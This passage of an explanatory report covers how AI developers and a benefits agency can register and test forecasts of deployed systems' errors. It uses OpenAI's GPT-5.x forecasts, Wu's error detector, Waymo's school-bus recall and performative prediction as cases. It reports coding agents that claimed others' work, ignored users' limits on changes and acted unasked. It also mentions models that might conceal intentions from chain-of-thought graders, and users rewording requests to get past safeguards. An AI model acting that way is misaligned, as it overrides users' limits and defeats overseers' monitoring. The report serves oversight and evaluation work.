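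OpenAI also misjudged the effect of its other safeguards. The system card of March 5 gave early forecasts for the 11 categories of disallowed content and stated that real rates should be lower, because the simulation left out the systems that block bad replies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) state in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the production rates in this line of research reflect the full set of safeguards. Yet Williams and colleagues later observed rates higher than the card's forecasts in 10 of the 11 categories. For sexual content, the forecast was 47 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 110. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because OpenAI changed its methods between the two publications, and even the rate given for GPT-5.2's sexual content rose from about 60 to 89. But OpenAI had predicted that real rates would be lower, which monitoring could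 refute, and the available evidence goes against that prediction.

### What a single reply and an automated grader can miss

The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so in a long conversation GPT-5.4 continues from what GPT-5.2 said earlier, and the simulation doesn't show how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may be true on average but not for behaviour that builds up gradually. Emotional reliance may be one such behaviour, since a user probably comes to depend on a chatbot over many exchanges. The estimated error from changed conversations is at most a factor of about 2.5, which could explain most of the threefold forecast error in that category.

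The method also relies on GPT-5 Thinking to grade both the simulated and the real replies. Using the same grader makes the comparison fair, but it hides any mistakes the grader makes in both sets. An accurate forecast is therefore evidence only that OpenAI can predict what GPT-5 Thinking will flag.

For the deceptive behaviours, the grader also reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it replies. Without this, a fabricated fact would be hard to tell from an honest mistake. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to conceal their intentions. The measured rate of deception and the forecast would then both fall, even if the model had become more deceptive.

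OpenAI replayed about 200,000 conversations, too few to measure very rare behaviour. It states that its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Simulating coding agents

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read or change files, run programs or contact other computers. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat these calls on live systems, because it might do the damage that the simulation is supposed to predict. The files have also usually changed since the original task, so the model would not face the same situation.

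Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator makes up the result. To make the results realistic, they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The record of what originally happened lets the simulator reproduce accidents such as a service outage, which matters because unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave.

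Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real ending of a task over a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A poor judge would also be guessing, so they alternately improved the judge and the simulator over eight rounds. More tellingly, replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

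OpenAI used the method to study GPT-5.5 before its release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. For example, it more often treated existing work as its own, ignored users' limits on what it could change, and took action when users had only asked a question. On a scale from 0 to 4, misbehaviour of severity 3 occurred in 0.01 per cent of cases for both models, and severity 4 did not occur. Williams and colleagues do not compare these predictions with how GPT-5.5 behaved after release, so the accuracy of the forecasts has yet to be shown, although the work on coding agents shows that the replays are realistic.

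### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, it predicted that about 56 in every 100,000 ChatGPT replies would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that the estimates were sometimes significantly biased.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. It predicted 40 per cent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 produced, about 40 per cent fewer bad replies on mental health, and no other statistically significant change in disallowed content. These predictions compare simulations of the new and old models, so any bias common to both cancels out. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and found a median error of 1.2, which suggests the replay environment had improved.

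The same card should have reported how the GPT-5.5 forecasts had turned out, but OpenAI wrote that it could not check them fairly. It had changed the simulation so much that the new production rates were not comparable with the old forecasts. The harassment figures suggest the change was large. OpenAI forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of its April forecast for GPT-5.5, although it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. As of that card, GPT-5.4 was the only model in the series for which OpenAI had published both blinded forecasts and their outcomes.

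OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority for future system cards. The difficulty will return whenever it improves its graders or its replay software, which it has good reason to do often. It could keep the old forecasts testable by running the old graders on the new model's conversations before retiring them.

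## Deciding in advance what each result will change

Discovering that a forecast was wrong protects people only if someone acts on it. Suppose the benefits agency's advisers confirm 34 seriously wrong answers, when the developers had predicted at most 20 and agreed that 29 would prove them wrong. At the next meeting, everyone accepts that the prediction failed. But the service manager says that claimants like the assistant, a developer expects next month's update to deal with the worst errors, and someone from finance points out that the telephone line has lost half its staff. These are all reasonable points, and the meeting ends with a promise to keep monitoring the figures, as the agency was already doing.

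It is easy to decide before the release what should happen if there are 29 errors. Afterwards, the agency has to weigh a popular service and its staff's work against harm to claimants who mostly don't know they were misled. The developers should therefore agree on the consequence at the same time as the threshold, and give someone the authority to carry it out. They should also choose a consequence that people would be willing to carry out. If 29 errors meant scrapping the assistant, the advisers would be under pressure not to count doubtful answers as errors once the count reached 28.

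### A decision table for the benefits chatbot

The table below assumes, as before, that the agency samples 100,000 answers from weeks two to five and that its telephone advisers make 100 serious errors per 100,000 answers.

| Result | What counts as this result | Who acts, and how fast | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor broken | The screening model flags fewer than 190 of the 200 planted errors, or more than a tenth of the logs are missing | Head of monitoring, the same day | Halt any expansion, repair the monitor and repeat the check within four weeks. Treat a second failure as a refutation |
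| Not refuted | 0 to 20 confirmed errors | Service manager, within a week | Let the assistant take on more benefits, with a new expectation for them |
| Inconclusive | 21 to 28 | Head of monitoring, within two weeks | Halt any expansion and check another 100,000 answers from the same weeks. A total of 54 or more refutes the expectation; a lower total does not |
| Refuted | 29 to 99 | Service manager, within one working day | Make the assistant link to the guidance pages, without advice of its own, for the benefits with the most errors. Revise the safety case before restoring them |
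| Refuted, and no better than the telephone line | 100 or more | Engineer on duty, within an hour and without asking permission | Switch the assistant off and send claimants to the telephone line |

Before anyone sees the error count, the head of monitoring has to decide whether the monitor worked, so that the count can't influence the decision. If the monitor fails a second time, the expectation counts as refuted, because a developer could otherwise avoid bad news indefinitely by never repairing the monitor.

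The limit for a clear pass is 20 because a count of 20 or fewer would occur less than 4 per cent of the time if the true rate were 30 per 100,000. Counts from 21 to 28 are less conclusive, so the agency takes a second sample. It must also set the rule for that sample in advance. With a limit of 54 for both samples together, the overall risk of refuting a correct prediction is at most 4.5 per cent, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 30 per 100,000 rises from 60 to 82 per cent.

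Only the last row calls for switching the assistant off completely. A count of 34 shows that the developers misjudged their system, but sending every claimant to telephone advisers who make three times as many errors would do more harm than good. The safety of a rollback depends on what people would use instead. A rollback is also impossible if the assistant gives a million answers a month and the agency has dismissed most of its telephone staff. The agency should rehearse the switch-off with real callers before release, and keep enough advisers to take over until the window closes.

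Switching the software off doesn't correct the wrong answers people have already received. At 34 serious errors per 100,000 answers, a million answers contain about 340, and reviewers have found only a tenth of them in the sample. So whoever acts on either kind of refutation also needs to search the full logs for similar answers and write to the claimants who received them, if the agency knows who they are.

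### An error detector promoted by rules

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes using rules of this kind to decide when an error detector was ready for use. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that writes digests and analyses. The system sometimes turns an internal error into convincing text. Once, the agents treated error pages as source material and wrote about a "platform crisis" that did not exist. The detector searches each day's output for such cases with five fixed rules. It passes anything suspicious to a language model, whose findings count only if it quotes the offending words exactly.

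Wu first ran the detector in *shadow mode*, on live data but without affecting anything. On the first run, one rule mistook repeated star ratings for meaningless filler, and Wu corrected it the same day. The registered shadow period began the next day, and the detector raised no alerts in 26 days. Before reading those data, Wu had set three criteria for taking the detector live: no uncorrected pattern of false alarms, either one confirmed catch or a period without alerts, and almost no calls to the language model on quiet days. The detector met all three and went live in late July. From then on, an alert was supposed to lower the system's quality scores and call in a human.

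A detector that was not running would have met the same criteria. Wu acknowledges promoting the detector before it had proven its value in live use, but argues that waiting indefinitely for it to catch a first failure would also be a bias. Promoting it was defensible here because changing one setting returns it to shadow mode. There was also some evidence from old cases, since the detector caught all six known failures in an offline test, though it caught none of four new kinds. A better criterion would have required it to find errors planted in the live output, as the benefits agency's screening model must.

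For the live period, Wu froze an analysis protocol that fixed which days would count, how to judge an alert, and what to report if there were none. The paper's abstract places the freeze before the live period opened, but its detailed account dates it to 31 July, five days after live running began and before Wu read the data. Like OpenAI's revised forecasts for GPT-5.4, the protocol was therefore set after deployment began but without knowledge of the outcomes.

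The detector raised no alerts in 12 observed live days. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as "undefined".

Wu lists three occasions when the frozen rules prevented a more convenient choice. The first live day was the most tempting to include, but the rules excluded it because Wu had added the field recording the detector's mode partway through that day. Two reports were labelled as live before the field existed, but the rules relied on the field rather than the label. The rules also prohibited describing a period without false alarms as 100 per cent precision. Only the third occasion affected what readers would believe, because the detector had raised no alerts on the disputed days either, whereas "100 per cent precision" would have suggested that it had caught something. Twelve days without alerts are not strong evidence against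 false alarms, which could still occur on as many as 22 per cent of days.

Meanwhile, Wu recorded ten failures of the detector itself, none of which its ordinary operation caught. Half of them could make a broken detector look like a healthy system:

- It spent five days scanning three disabled jobs because it was looking in the wrong place.
- The program that launched it never loaded the setting for live mode, so switching it on would have changed nothing. Wu found this fault while preparing the switch.
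- On the first live day, alerts could not affect the quality scores, although the reports stated that they did.
- If it failed to write its daily report, it would still have recorded a success.
- Its list of failure codes was out of date, so it would have logged a day of total collapse as free of anomalies.

The other five produced false or misleading evidence. The detector reported that a complete text was cut off because it had sampled only the first 2,000 characters, and it twice reported that a working filter for repeated links had failed. Its own software tests added fake failures to the production record about three times a day for about two months, and preview runs also contaminated the record. Another fault would have shown the language model's 90 per cent confidence that a text was fine as 90 per cent confidence that it was faulty.

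The detector could miss failures of the kind Wu had built it to catch, so a lack of alerts did not mean there were no failures. On 18 August, nine days after the study closed, a person reading a nightly analysis noticed two false credibility labels that none of the detector's five rules could detect. By 5 October, the detector had logged another 56 live entries without an alert.

The study covers one author's small system. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped build the detector and drafted the manuscript under Wu's supervision, so the same pair built, judged and reported on the detector. Wu had no comparable system without registered rules, so the study illustrates a protocol but does not show that it has any effect.

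### Which belief was wrong

Wu's detector gave false alarms about a filter that worked, and a monitor can likewise make a developer's correct prediction look wrong. A failed prediction doesn't show which of the beliefs behind it was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. The benefits agency, for example, based its expectation on the claim that the assistant rarely makes serious errors about the benefits covered in its pre-release test, and on the assumption that claimants mostly ask about those benefits. A count of 34 could mean that the claim, the assumption or the monitor is wrong.

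How much blame each deserves depends partly on how far the developers trusted it beforehand. Suppose they were 90 per cent sure of the claim, 80 per cent sure of the assumption and 95 per cent sure of the monitor. Suppose also that these are independent, and that the agency gets a refuting count whenever at least one of them fails and never otherwise. The probability of such a count is then

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.316

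If it happens, the probability that the assumption is false is 0.2 ÷ 0.316, or 63 per cent. The probability is 32 per cent for the claim and 16 per cent for the monitor. The three figures add up to more than 100 per cent because more than one of these things can fail at once. If the developers hadn't recorded their confidence before the release, they could now claim that they had never trusted the monitor.

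The agency should still check the monitor first, although it is the least likely cause, because every later check depends on its output. The advisers might have been too strict, so the agency can ask colleagues to grade the 34 answers again. It should mix in 34 answers that the first advisers accepted, without saying which are which. If the colleagues saw only the confirmed errors, their disagreements could only lower the error count.

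Next, the agency should confirm that the answers it tested came from the right model and were given to the public in the right weeks. Then it can check its assumptions. If 35 per cent of the questions concern benefits that were missing from the pre-release test, and so do most of the errors, a wrong assumption about what people would ask is the likely cause. The list of assumptions should also include those about the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's assumption that it had isolated the agents it was testing proved false, and an outside company was the first to disclose the resulting intrusion.

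If all of these pass their checks, the claim is wrong. The agency should carry out the action in the decision table within one working day, without waiting for this conclusion. It should continue the checks and restore the service if the monitor proves to be at fault.

The developers will probably find an explanation that saves the claim, which Popper acknowledged is always possible. They should have to use that explanation to predict something new. For example, if they blame most of the errors on questions about the abolished grant, they can block that subject and predict at most 20 serious errors per 100,000 in the following month. A count of 31 would refute the explanation too, and the developers should then give up the claim rather than look for another explanation.

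Sometimes the rules need to change. Halfway through the window, the advisers might notice that the agency's definition of a serious error omits wrong advice that leads someone to repay money she doesn't owe. The agency should publish the new definition with a version number and a date, keep the old version beside it, and record the reason for the change and any results it had already seen. If nobody had seen any results, the new definition can replace the old one. If anyone had, the agency should report the count under both definitions and use the old one to decide what happens.

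Williams and colleagues came close to this when they amended OpenAI's registration for GPT-5.4, because they reported the results at every stage. Wu's paper likewise states that its first draft counted only eight of the detector's ten failures. A developer that already expects to change its system can describe the change in the first version of its registration, as makers of some medical devices do in their submissions to regulators.

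### Waymo's repair for stopped school buses

A repair also needs an expectation. Wu's system once cited sources almost entirely from one month because it sampled from one end of its archive. The first repair only moved the bias to the other end, yet it passed 22 tests, none of which checked which months' sources a reader would see.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had a more serious version of this problem in autumn 2025, when its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. This is illegal while a bus has its red lights flashing. Waymo described one cause in a filing to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release in August had changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. A car that had stopped for a bus could then treat itself as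 blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) says Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. A month later, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). As reported, neither statement included a numerical target, a period for meeting it, or a consequence for missing it.

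By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. In early December, Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven of the district's buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The Texas Tribune (2026) gave a total of 25 in early March.

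Whether these violations refute the repair depends on what Waymo had predicted.

| Possible expectation | Refuting observation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The update removes the fault described in the filing | A car with the new software drives on to get out of a bus's way | Waymo dated the last known citation from this fault to 14 November |
| Waymo's cars no longer pass stopped school buses illegally | One violation after 17 November | Refuted by about six violations in Austin by early March |
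| They do so less often than before | The weekly count doesn't fall | The count fell from about 1.5 a week to 0.4 |
| They do so less often than human drivers | A higher rate per stopped bus they meet | The ticket counts can't settle this without the number of buses met |

The fall in the weekly count is only rough evidence of improvement, because the later period includes the winter holidays and neither figure accounts for how many cars were running. Still, the district and Waymo could both be right. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and a single later violation was enough to show that it didn't have one. Waymo maintained that its performance had improved and was better than that of human drivers.

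They also had not agreed on a measurement window. The district counted from 5 November, when Waymo had only begun to install the update, so cars with the old software may have committed some of the five violations in its letter. The update also addressed only part of the problem. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of Austin's first 19 without that explanation.

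The two sides also compared Waymo with people differently. According to Fox 7 Austin, the district's assistant police chief said about 98 per cent of drivers who got a ticket in the autumn term did not get a second. However, all of Waymo's cars share one automated driver, which presumably encounters far more school buses than any person. It could be safer per bus than most people and still get more tickets. The comparison is better evidence on whether correction works, since people usually change their behaviour after a ticket.

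The violation of 12 January shows the Duhem problem in practice. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, reports that the Waymo car stopped and asked a remote human assistant in Michigan whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. This incident would not refute a prediction only that the new software would stop cars from moving off to clear the way. But parents care whether the service as a whole obeys the law around school buses, and the incident would refute a prediction that it does, because the service includes the people who advise the cars.

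NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, before the repair. In 2026, it opened another inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA said it opened the inquiry because most incidents occurred after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. By Austin's count, most occurred before the repair was complete, so NHTSA is presumably counting a different set of incidents. NHTSA has not yet announced a finding.

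Waymo has been willing to narrow its service in other cases. When it found in 2026 that its software could let cars drive into standing water, it added weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that could let cars enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. In Austin, suspending service came up only after children had been put at risk, and the regulator had to ask what Waymo intended. In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company had stopped or would stop driving at school times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo could have answered the first question before it installed the update, by promising to suspend service at those times if any car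 with the new software illegally passed a school bus.

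## When users change their behaviour in response to the system

The benefits agency based its prediction on questions that people used to ask by telephone. Once the assistant is live, claimants learn what it is good at, tell their friends, and perhaps read about it in a newspaper. The *user response* is the change that a system, or a forecast about it, causes in what people ask, trust or do. It can make a well-founded prediction fail, or leave the prediction correct while more people come to harm.

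### Five ways users can upset an expectation

Claimants may bring different questions. Suppose the assistant makes 10 serious errors per 100,000 answers on simple matters such as payment dates, and 60 on appeals. If a fifth of the questions concern appeals, the overall rate is 20. If claimants come to trust the assistant with harder problems, and half the questions concern appeals, the rate is 35, although the assistant handles each kind of question as well as before. The developers were wrong about the population. (In OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, changed conversations accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.)

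The mix can also shift the other way. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe models in which a system changes the proportions of two groups of users without changing either group. If people with appeals get bad answers and return to the telephone, until they ask only a tenth of the questions, the assistant's error rate falls to 15. The agency would then mistake the loss of the people it served worst for an improvement in the assistant. It can guard against both mistakes by predicting the error rate for each kind of question and each kind's share of the total.

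Claimants may also check fewer answers, or start using the assistant where a mistake would cost them more. The error rate can then match the prediction, but it no longer indicates how many people lose money.

If the agency trains the assistant on claimants' ratings, users change the system. Claimants probably give better ratings to answers that tell them they qualify, so the assistant might start telling too many of them that they do. The agency's expectation covers the model that is live on release day, and an update in week four would mix errors from two models in one count. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses a related case, in which a model's outputs end up in the training data of later models. It reports a proof that such retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough, but retraining can converge to a bad model.

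Some users try to get past safeguards, for example by rewording a request for help with inventing symptoms on a disability form until the assistant complies. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, simulate a milder version of this, in which loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a bank's scoring model. The applicants can change some things, such as how many credit lines they have open, but not their age, and larger changes are harder to make. For the agency, evasion can alter the rate it predicted and also make its measurement of that rate less accurate. Its screening model may catch 95 per cent of the errors that advisers plant but very few of those in conversations that users have deliberately disguised.

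Finally, people may react to the forecast. If the agency announces that its assistant is nearly always right, some claimants will stop checking the answers, so the forecast will affect the result that the agency compares it with.

### Fewer errors and more harm

Suppose the agency piloted its assistant last year with claimants who were wary of it. The released version makes half as many serious errors, and claimants now trust it.

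| | Pilot | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 100,000 answers | 40 | 20 |
| Share of answers that claimants act on unchecked | 25% | 60% |
| Serious errors acted on unchecked, per 100,000 answers | 10 | 12 |

The developers correctly predicted at most 20 serious errors, but the number of errors that harmed claimants rose from 10 to 12. Halving the error rate reduces harm only if the share of answers that users leave unchecked less than doubles. Here, the benefit disappears once that share reaches 50 per cent. The improvement may itself make users less cautious, since people who rarely catch the assistant in a mistake have less reason to keep checking.

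An expectation about harmful errors, such as at most 10 per 100,000 answers, could address this, but it would be harder to test because harmful errors are rarer than errors in general. With a sample of 100,000 answers and a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the agency would need to find at least 16 harmful errors to refute the expectation. If the true rate were 12 per 100,000, it would find that many only 16 per cent of the time. Even with a million answers, it would refute the expectation less than 60 per cent of the time.

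How often people check answers is much easier to measure, because checking is common. The agency could therefore write a separate expectation about it:

> In weeks two to five after release, at most 30 per cent of claimants who act on an answer will do so without opening the official guidance or asking an adviser. A week after their conversations, we will ask 200 randomly chosen claimants who acted on an answer whether they did either first. If 72 or more say they did neither, our expectation was wrong.

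This test would wrongly reject a correct prediction 4 per cent of the time. It would detect a true share of 40 per cent about 89 per cent of the time, and a share of 60 per cent almost always. Two hundred interviews would therefore reveal a problem that a million graded answers might miss.

People may say in interviews that they checked an answer when they didn't, so the agency should compare what they say with its records of who opened the guidance. It also matters which answers they check. If claimants look up answers that seem odd, they will miss the plausible errors, but errors overall will cause harm less often than the average rate of checking would suggest. If they check mainly when the subject is complicated and the assistant sounds unsure, a confident mistake may be more likely to cause harm than that rate would suggest. When the agency contacts claimants whose answers it has confirmed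 to be wrong, it can also ask whether they had checked, but there will be only about 20 of them. If 12 of the 20 hadn't checked, the true share of such claimants who don't check could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent.

The shares of 25 and 60 per cent are invented, and a real agency would have to measure its own. An afternoon's experiment with an AI adviser, using volunteers who have no money at stake, would be a poor guide to what claimants do after six months. Measurements from the pilot would be better, provided the agency repeats them after the release.

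### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that a model has no such effect on the data it will be used on.

They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people are using that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's *loss* on a case z, a penalty for its error, then its average loss in use is

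PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

They call this the *performative risk*. The model appears in it twice, because it determines both the answers and, in part, the questions. A pre-release test uses cases from D(φ), where φ is the previous model. Writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on distribution D, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk as follows:

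PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Replaying old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI did, estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's risk if users behave as they did with the old one. It doesn't measure how users' response to the new model changes that risk, which a developer learns only after release.

A developer can therefore reduce the loss by *learning*, which improves the model on the present cases, or by *steering* people towards cases that suit the model. If the benefits agency hid the option to ask about appeals, its error count would fall without any improvement in the assistant. The agency can distinguish steering from learning if it predicts and checks the share of each kind of question, not just the error rate.

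#### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the cases that the stable model brings about. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the cases that it brings about itself. In symbols,

- θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ
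- θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each five-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance of heads by one point. A forecast of 70 per cent is too low, because announcing it raises the chance to 74 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is stable, because announcing it makes the coin land heads 75 per cent of the time.

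Under squared-error loss, the optimal forecast is 83 per cent. The coin then lands heads about 77 per cent of the time, so the forecast is more than six points too high. Its average loss is still slightly lower than that of the stable forecast (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

A passed check gives only limited support for a model that influences the behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected at a stable point do not refute the model's optimality, and they compare such points to echo chambers. A forecaster who predicts 75 per cent and observes 75 per cent knows that the forecast fits the world it helped to create, but the match doesn't show that a different model would have led to worse outcomes.

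#### When retraining settles

Developers usually cope with changing users by retraining on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity* ε measures how strongly people react to a change in the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they bring about are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between two distributions is the average distance one would have to move the cases to turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The larger γ is, the less the best model shifts when the data change. The *smoothness* β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the cases or the parameters change.

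Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under the condition. So retraining settles if users react weakly enough relative to how firmly the data determine the model. In the coin example, retraining moves the forecast from 70 per cent to 74, then 74.8, then 74.96.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Similarly, a navigation app could send every driver down an empty road, causing a jam, and then send them all back. Each new model would fit the latest data perfectly but make wrong predictions once released. The developer needs to change how it releases models, because fitting past data more accurately won't help.

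Perdomo and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the loss, stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small, so retraining leads to a nearly optimal model. They also show that the two kinds of model need not be close in general.

#### What later work relaxed

The original result requires the developer to retrain on the full distribution each time. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) covers models that learn from one case at a time. The developer must repeatedly choose between releasing an update, which changes users' behaviour again, and collecting more data first. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, releasing every update works well when users react weakly, but waiting works better when they react strongly.

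The result also assumes that people respond to the model's parameters, which few of them see. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead lets the data distribution depend on the model's predictions. This is closer to the benefits assistant, because two versions that gave identical answers would affect claimants in the same way even if their parameters differed.

The most important extension for a measurement window accounts for the time people take to respond. In the original framework, people respond to each model as if it were their first, and the distribution changes once and then stays the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that traffic may adjust to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank rewards. In the *stateful* version, which they credit to Brown and others, the next distribution depends on both the current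 one and the model.

Suppose trust in the benefits assistant builds up in this way. The share of answers that claimants act on unchecked starts at 25 per cent, and each week a tenth of the remaining gap to 60 per cent disappears. After *t* weeks, the share is

0.6 − 0.35 × 0.9^t

If the system makes 20 serious errors per 100,000 answers, the number that cause harm starts at 5 and reaches about 7.9 when the window closes after week five. That is fewer than the pilot's 10, so the agency might well declare success. But the number passes 10 in about week 12 and eventually approaches 12. The agency could catch this by repeating the interviews in weeks 12 and 26, or by predicting the rise. A prediction that the share will be about 39 per cent by the end of week five and 50 per cent by week 12 would test whether the agency understands how its claimants are adapting.

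If the distribution changes after a release, the release may not be the cause. For example, benefit rates change every April whether or not the agency has an assistant. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting the part of such drift caused by a model's own predictions.

The theory identifies the quantities developers should look for but doesn't supply their values. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues say they know of no work that has recorded D(θ) by releasing different models and observing how people respond. Researchers instead use simulations, or real data to which they add an invented response. Kehrenberg and colleagues give good reasons for this. Real releases are expensive and sometimes unethical, and they show only how people react to the particular models released. As a result, nobody can look up ε for a chatbot, and a developer who claims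 that its users will hardly react should provide a measurement.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Popper named the "Oedipus effect" after the Greek legend in which Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy and so helps it come true. A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described.

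Suppose the benefits agency wants to announce how many harmful errors to expect. As before, the assistant makes 20 serious errors per 100,000 answers. If *r* is the share that claimants act on unchecked, the number of harmful errors is

H = 20r

Without an announcement, *r* is 0.6 and H is 12. But claimants become more careful when they hear a worrying number. If the agency publishes a forecast F, then

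r = 0.6 − 0.02F

When the agency publishes its forecast of 12 harmful errors per 100,000 answers, the unchecked share falls to 0.36 and harmful errors fall to 7.2. The forecast would have been correct if nobody had heard it, but publishing it prevented nearly five of those errors. Anyone comparing the forecast with the result would wrongly conclude that the agency had misjudged its assistant.

If the agency publishes 7.2 next time, claimants relax and the result is 9.1. To find a forecast that comes true, set F equal to H:

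F = 20(0.6 − 0.02F) = 12 − 0.4F

which gives F = 12/1.4, or about 8.6. If the agency publishes 8.6, there will be about 8.6 harmful errors.

#### When a self-confirming forecast exists

Simon (1954), writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), writing about prices, showed that under quite general conditions there is a public forecast that comes true even after people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which may affect events, from private ones, which do not. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe Grunberg and Modigliani's result, a public prediction can come true if the outcome has a lower and an upper limit and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

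In the agency's example, the rate of harmful errors must be between 0 and 20 per 100,000. A forecast of 0 would be too low, because the actual rate would be 12, and a forecast of 20 would be too high, because the actual rate would be 4. If the actual rate changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast between 0 and 20 must equal the rate that follows it.

The proof does not show where that point is. If claimants were only half as responsive as the agency thought, a forecast of 8.6 would lead to a result of about 10.3. The agency could instead find the right number by trial and error, publishing each result as its next forecast. If claimants are as responsive as the agency thought, this works because each miss is 0.4 times as large as the last, in the opposite direction. If they were three times as responsive, a forecast of 12 would lead all of them to check and reduce harmful errors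 to zero, and a forecast of zero would then bring back the original 12. A forecast of about 5.5 would still come true, but the agency would never reach it this way.

People can also move towards a forecast. Election researchers speak of a bandwagon effect when voters join the predicted winner and an underdog effect when they turn to the other side. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple formula for an outcome that drifts towards the forecast. If the true probability is *p* and an expert announces *q*, the new probability is

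αq + (1 − α)p

where α is the strength of the effect. With α = 0.25, an expert who announces 90 per cent for an event with a true chance of 60 per cent raises that chance to 67.5. The exaggeration then looks less bad than it was. In the paper's other formula, confident forecasts push the outcome back towards 50 per cent, as when supporters of a certain winner stay at home. The same announcement would then lower the chance to about 54 per cent.

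#### When the response jumps

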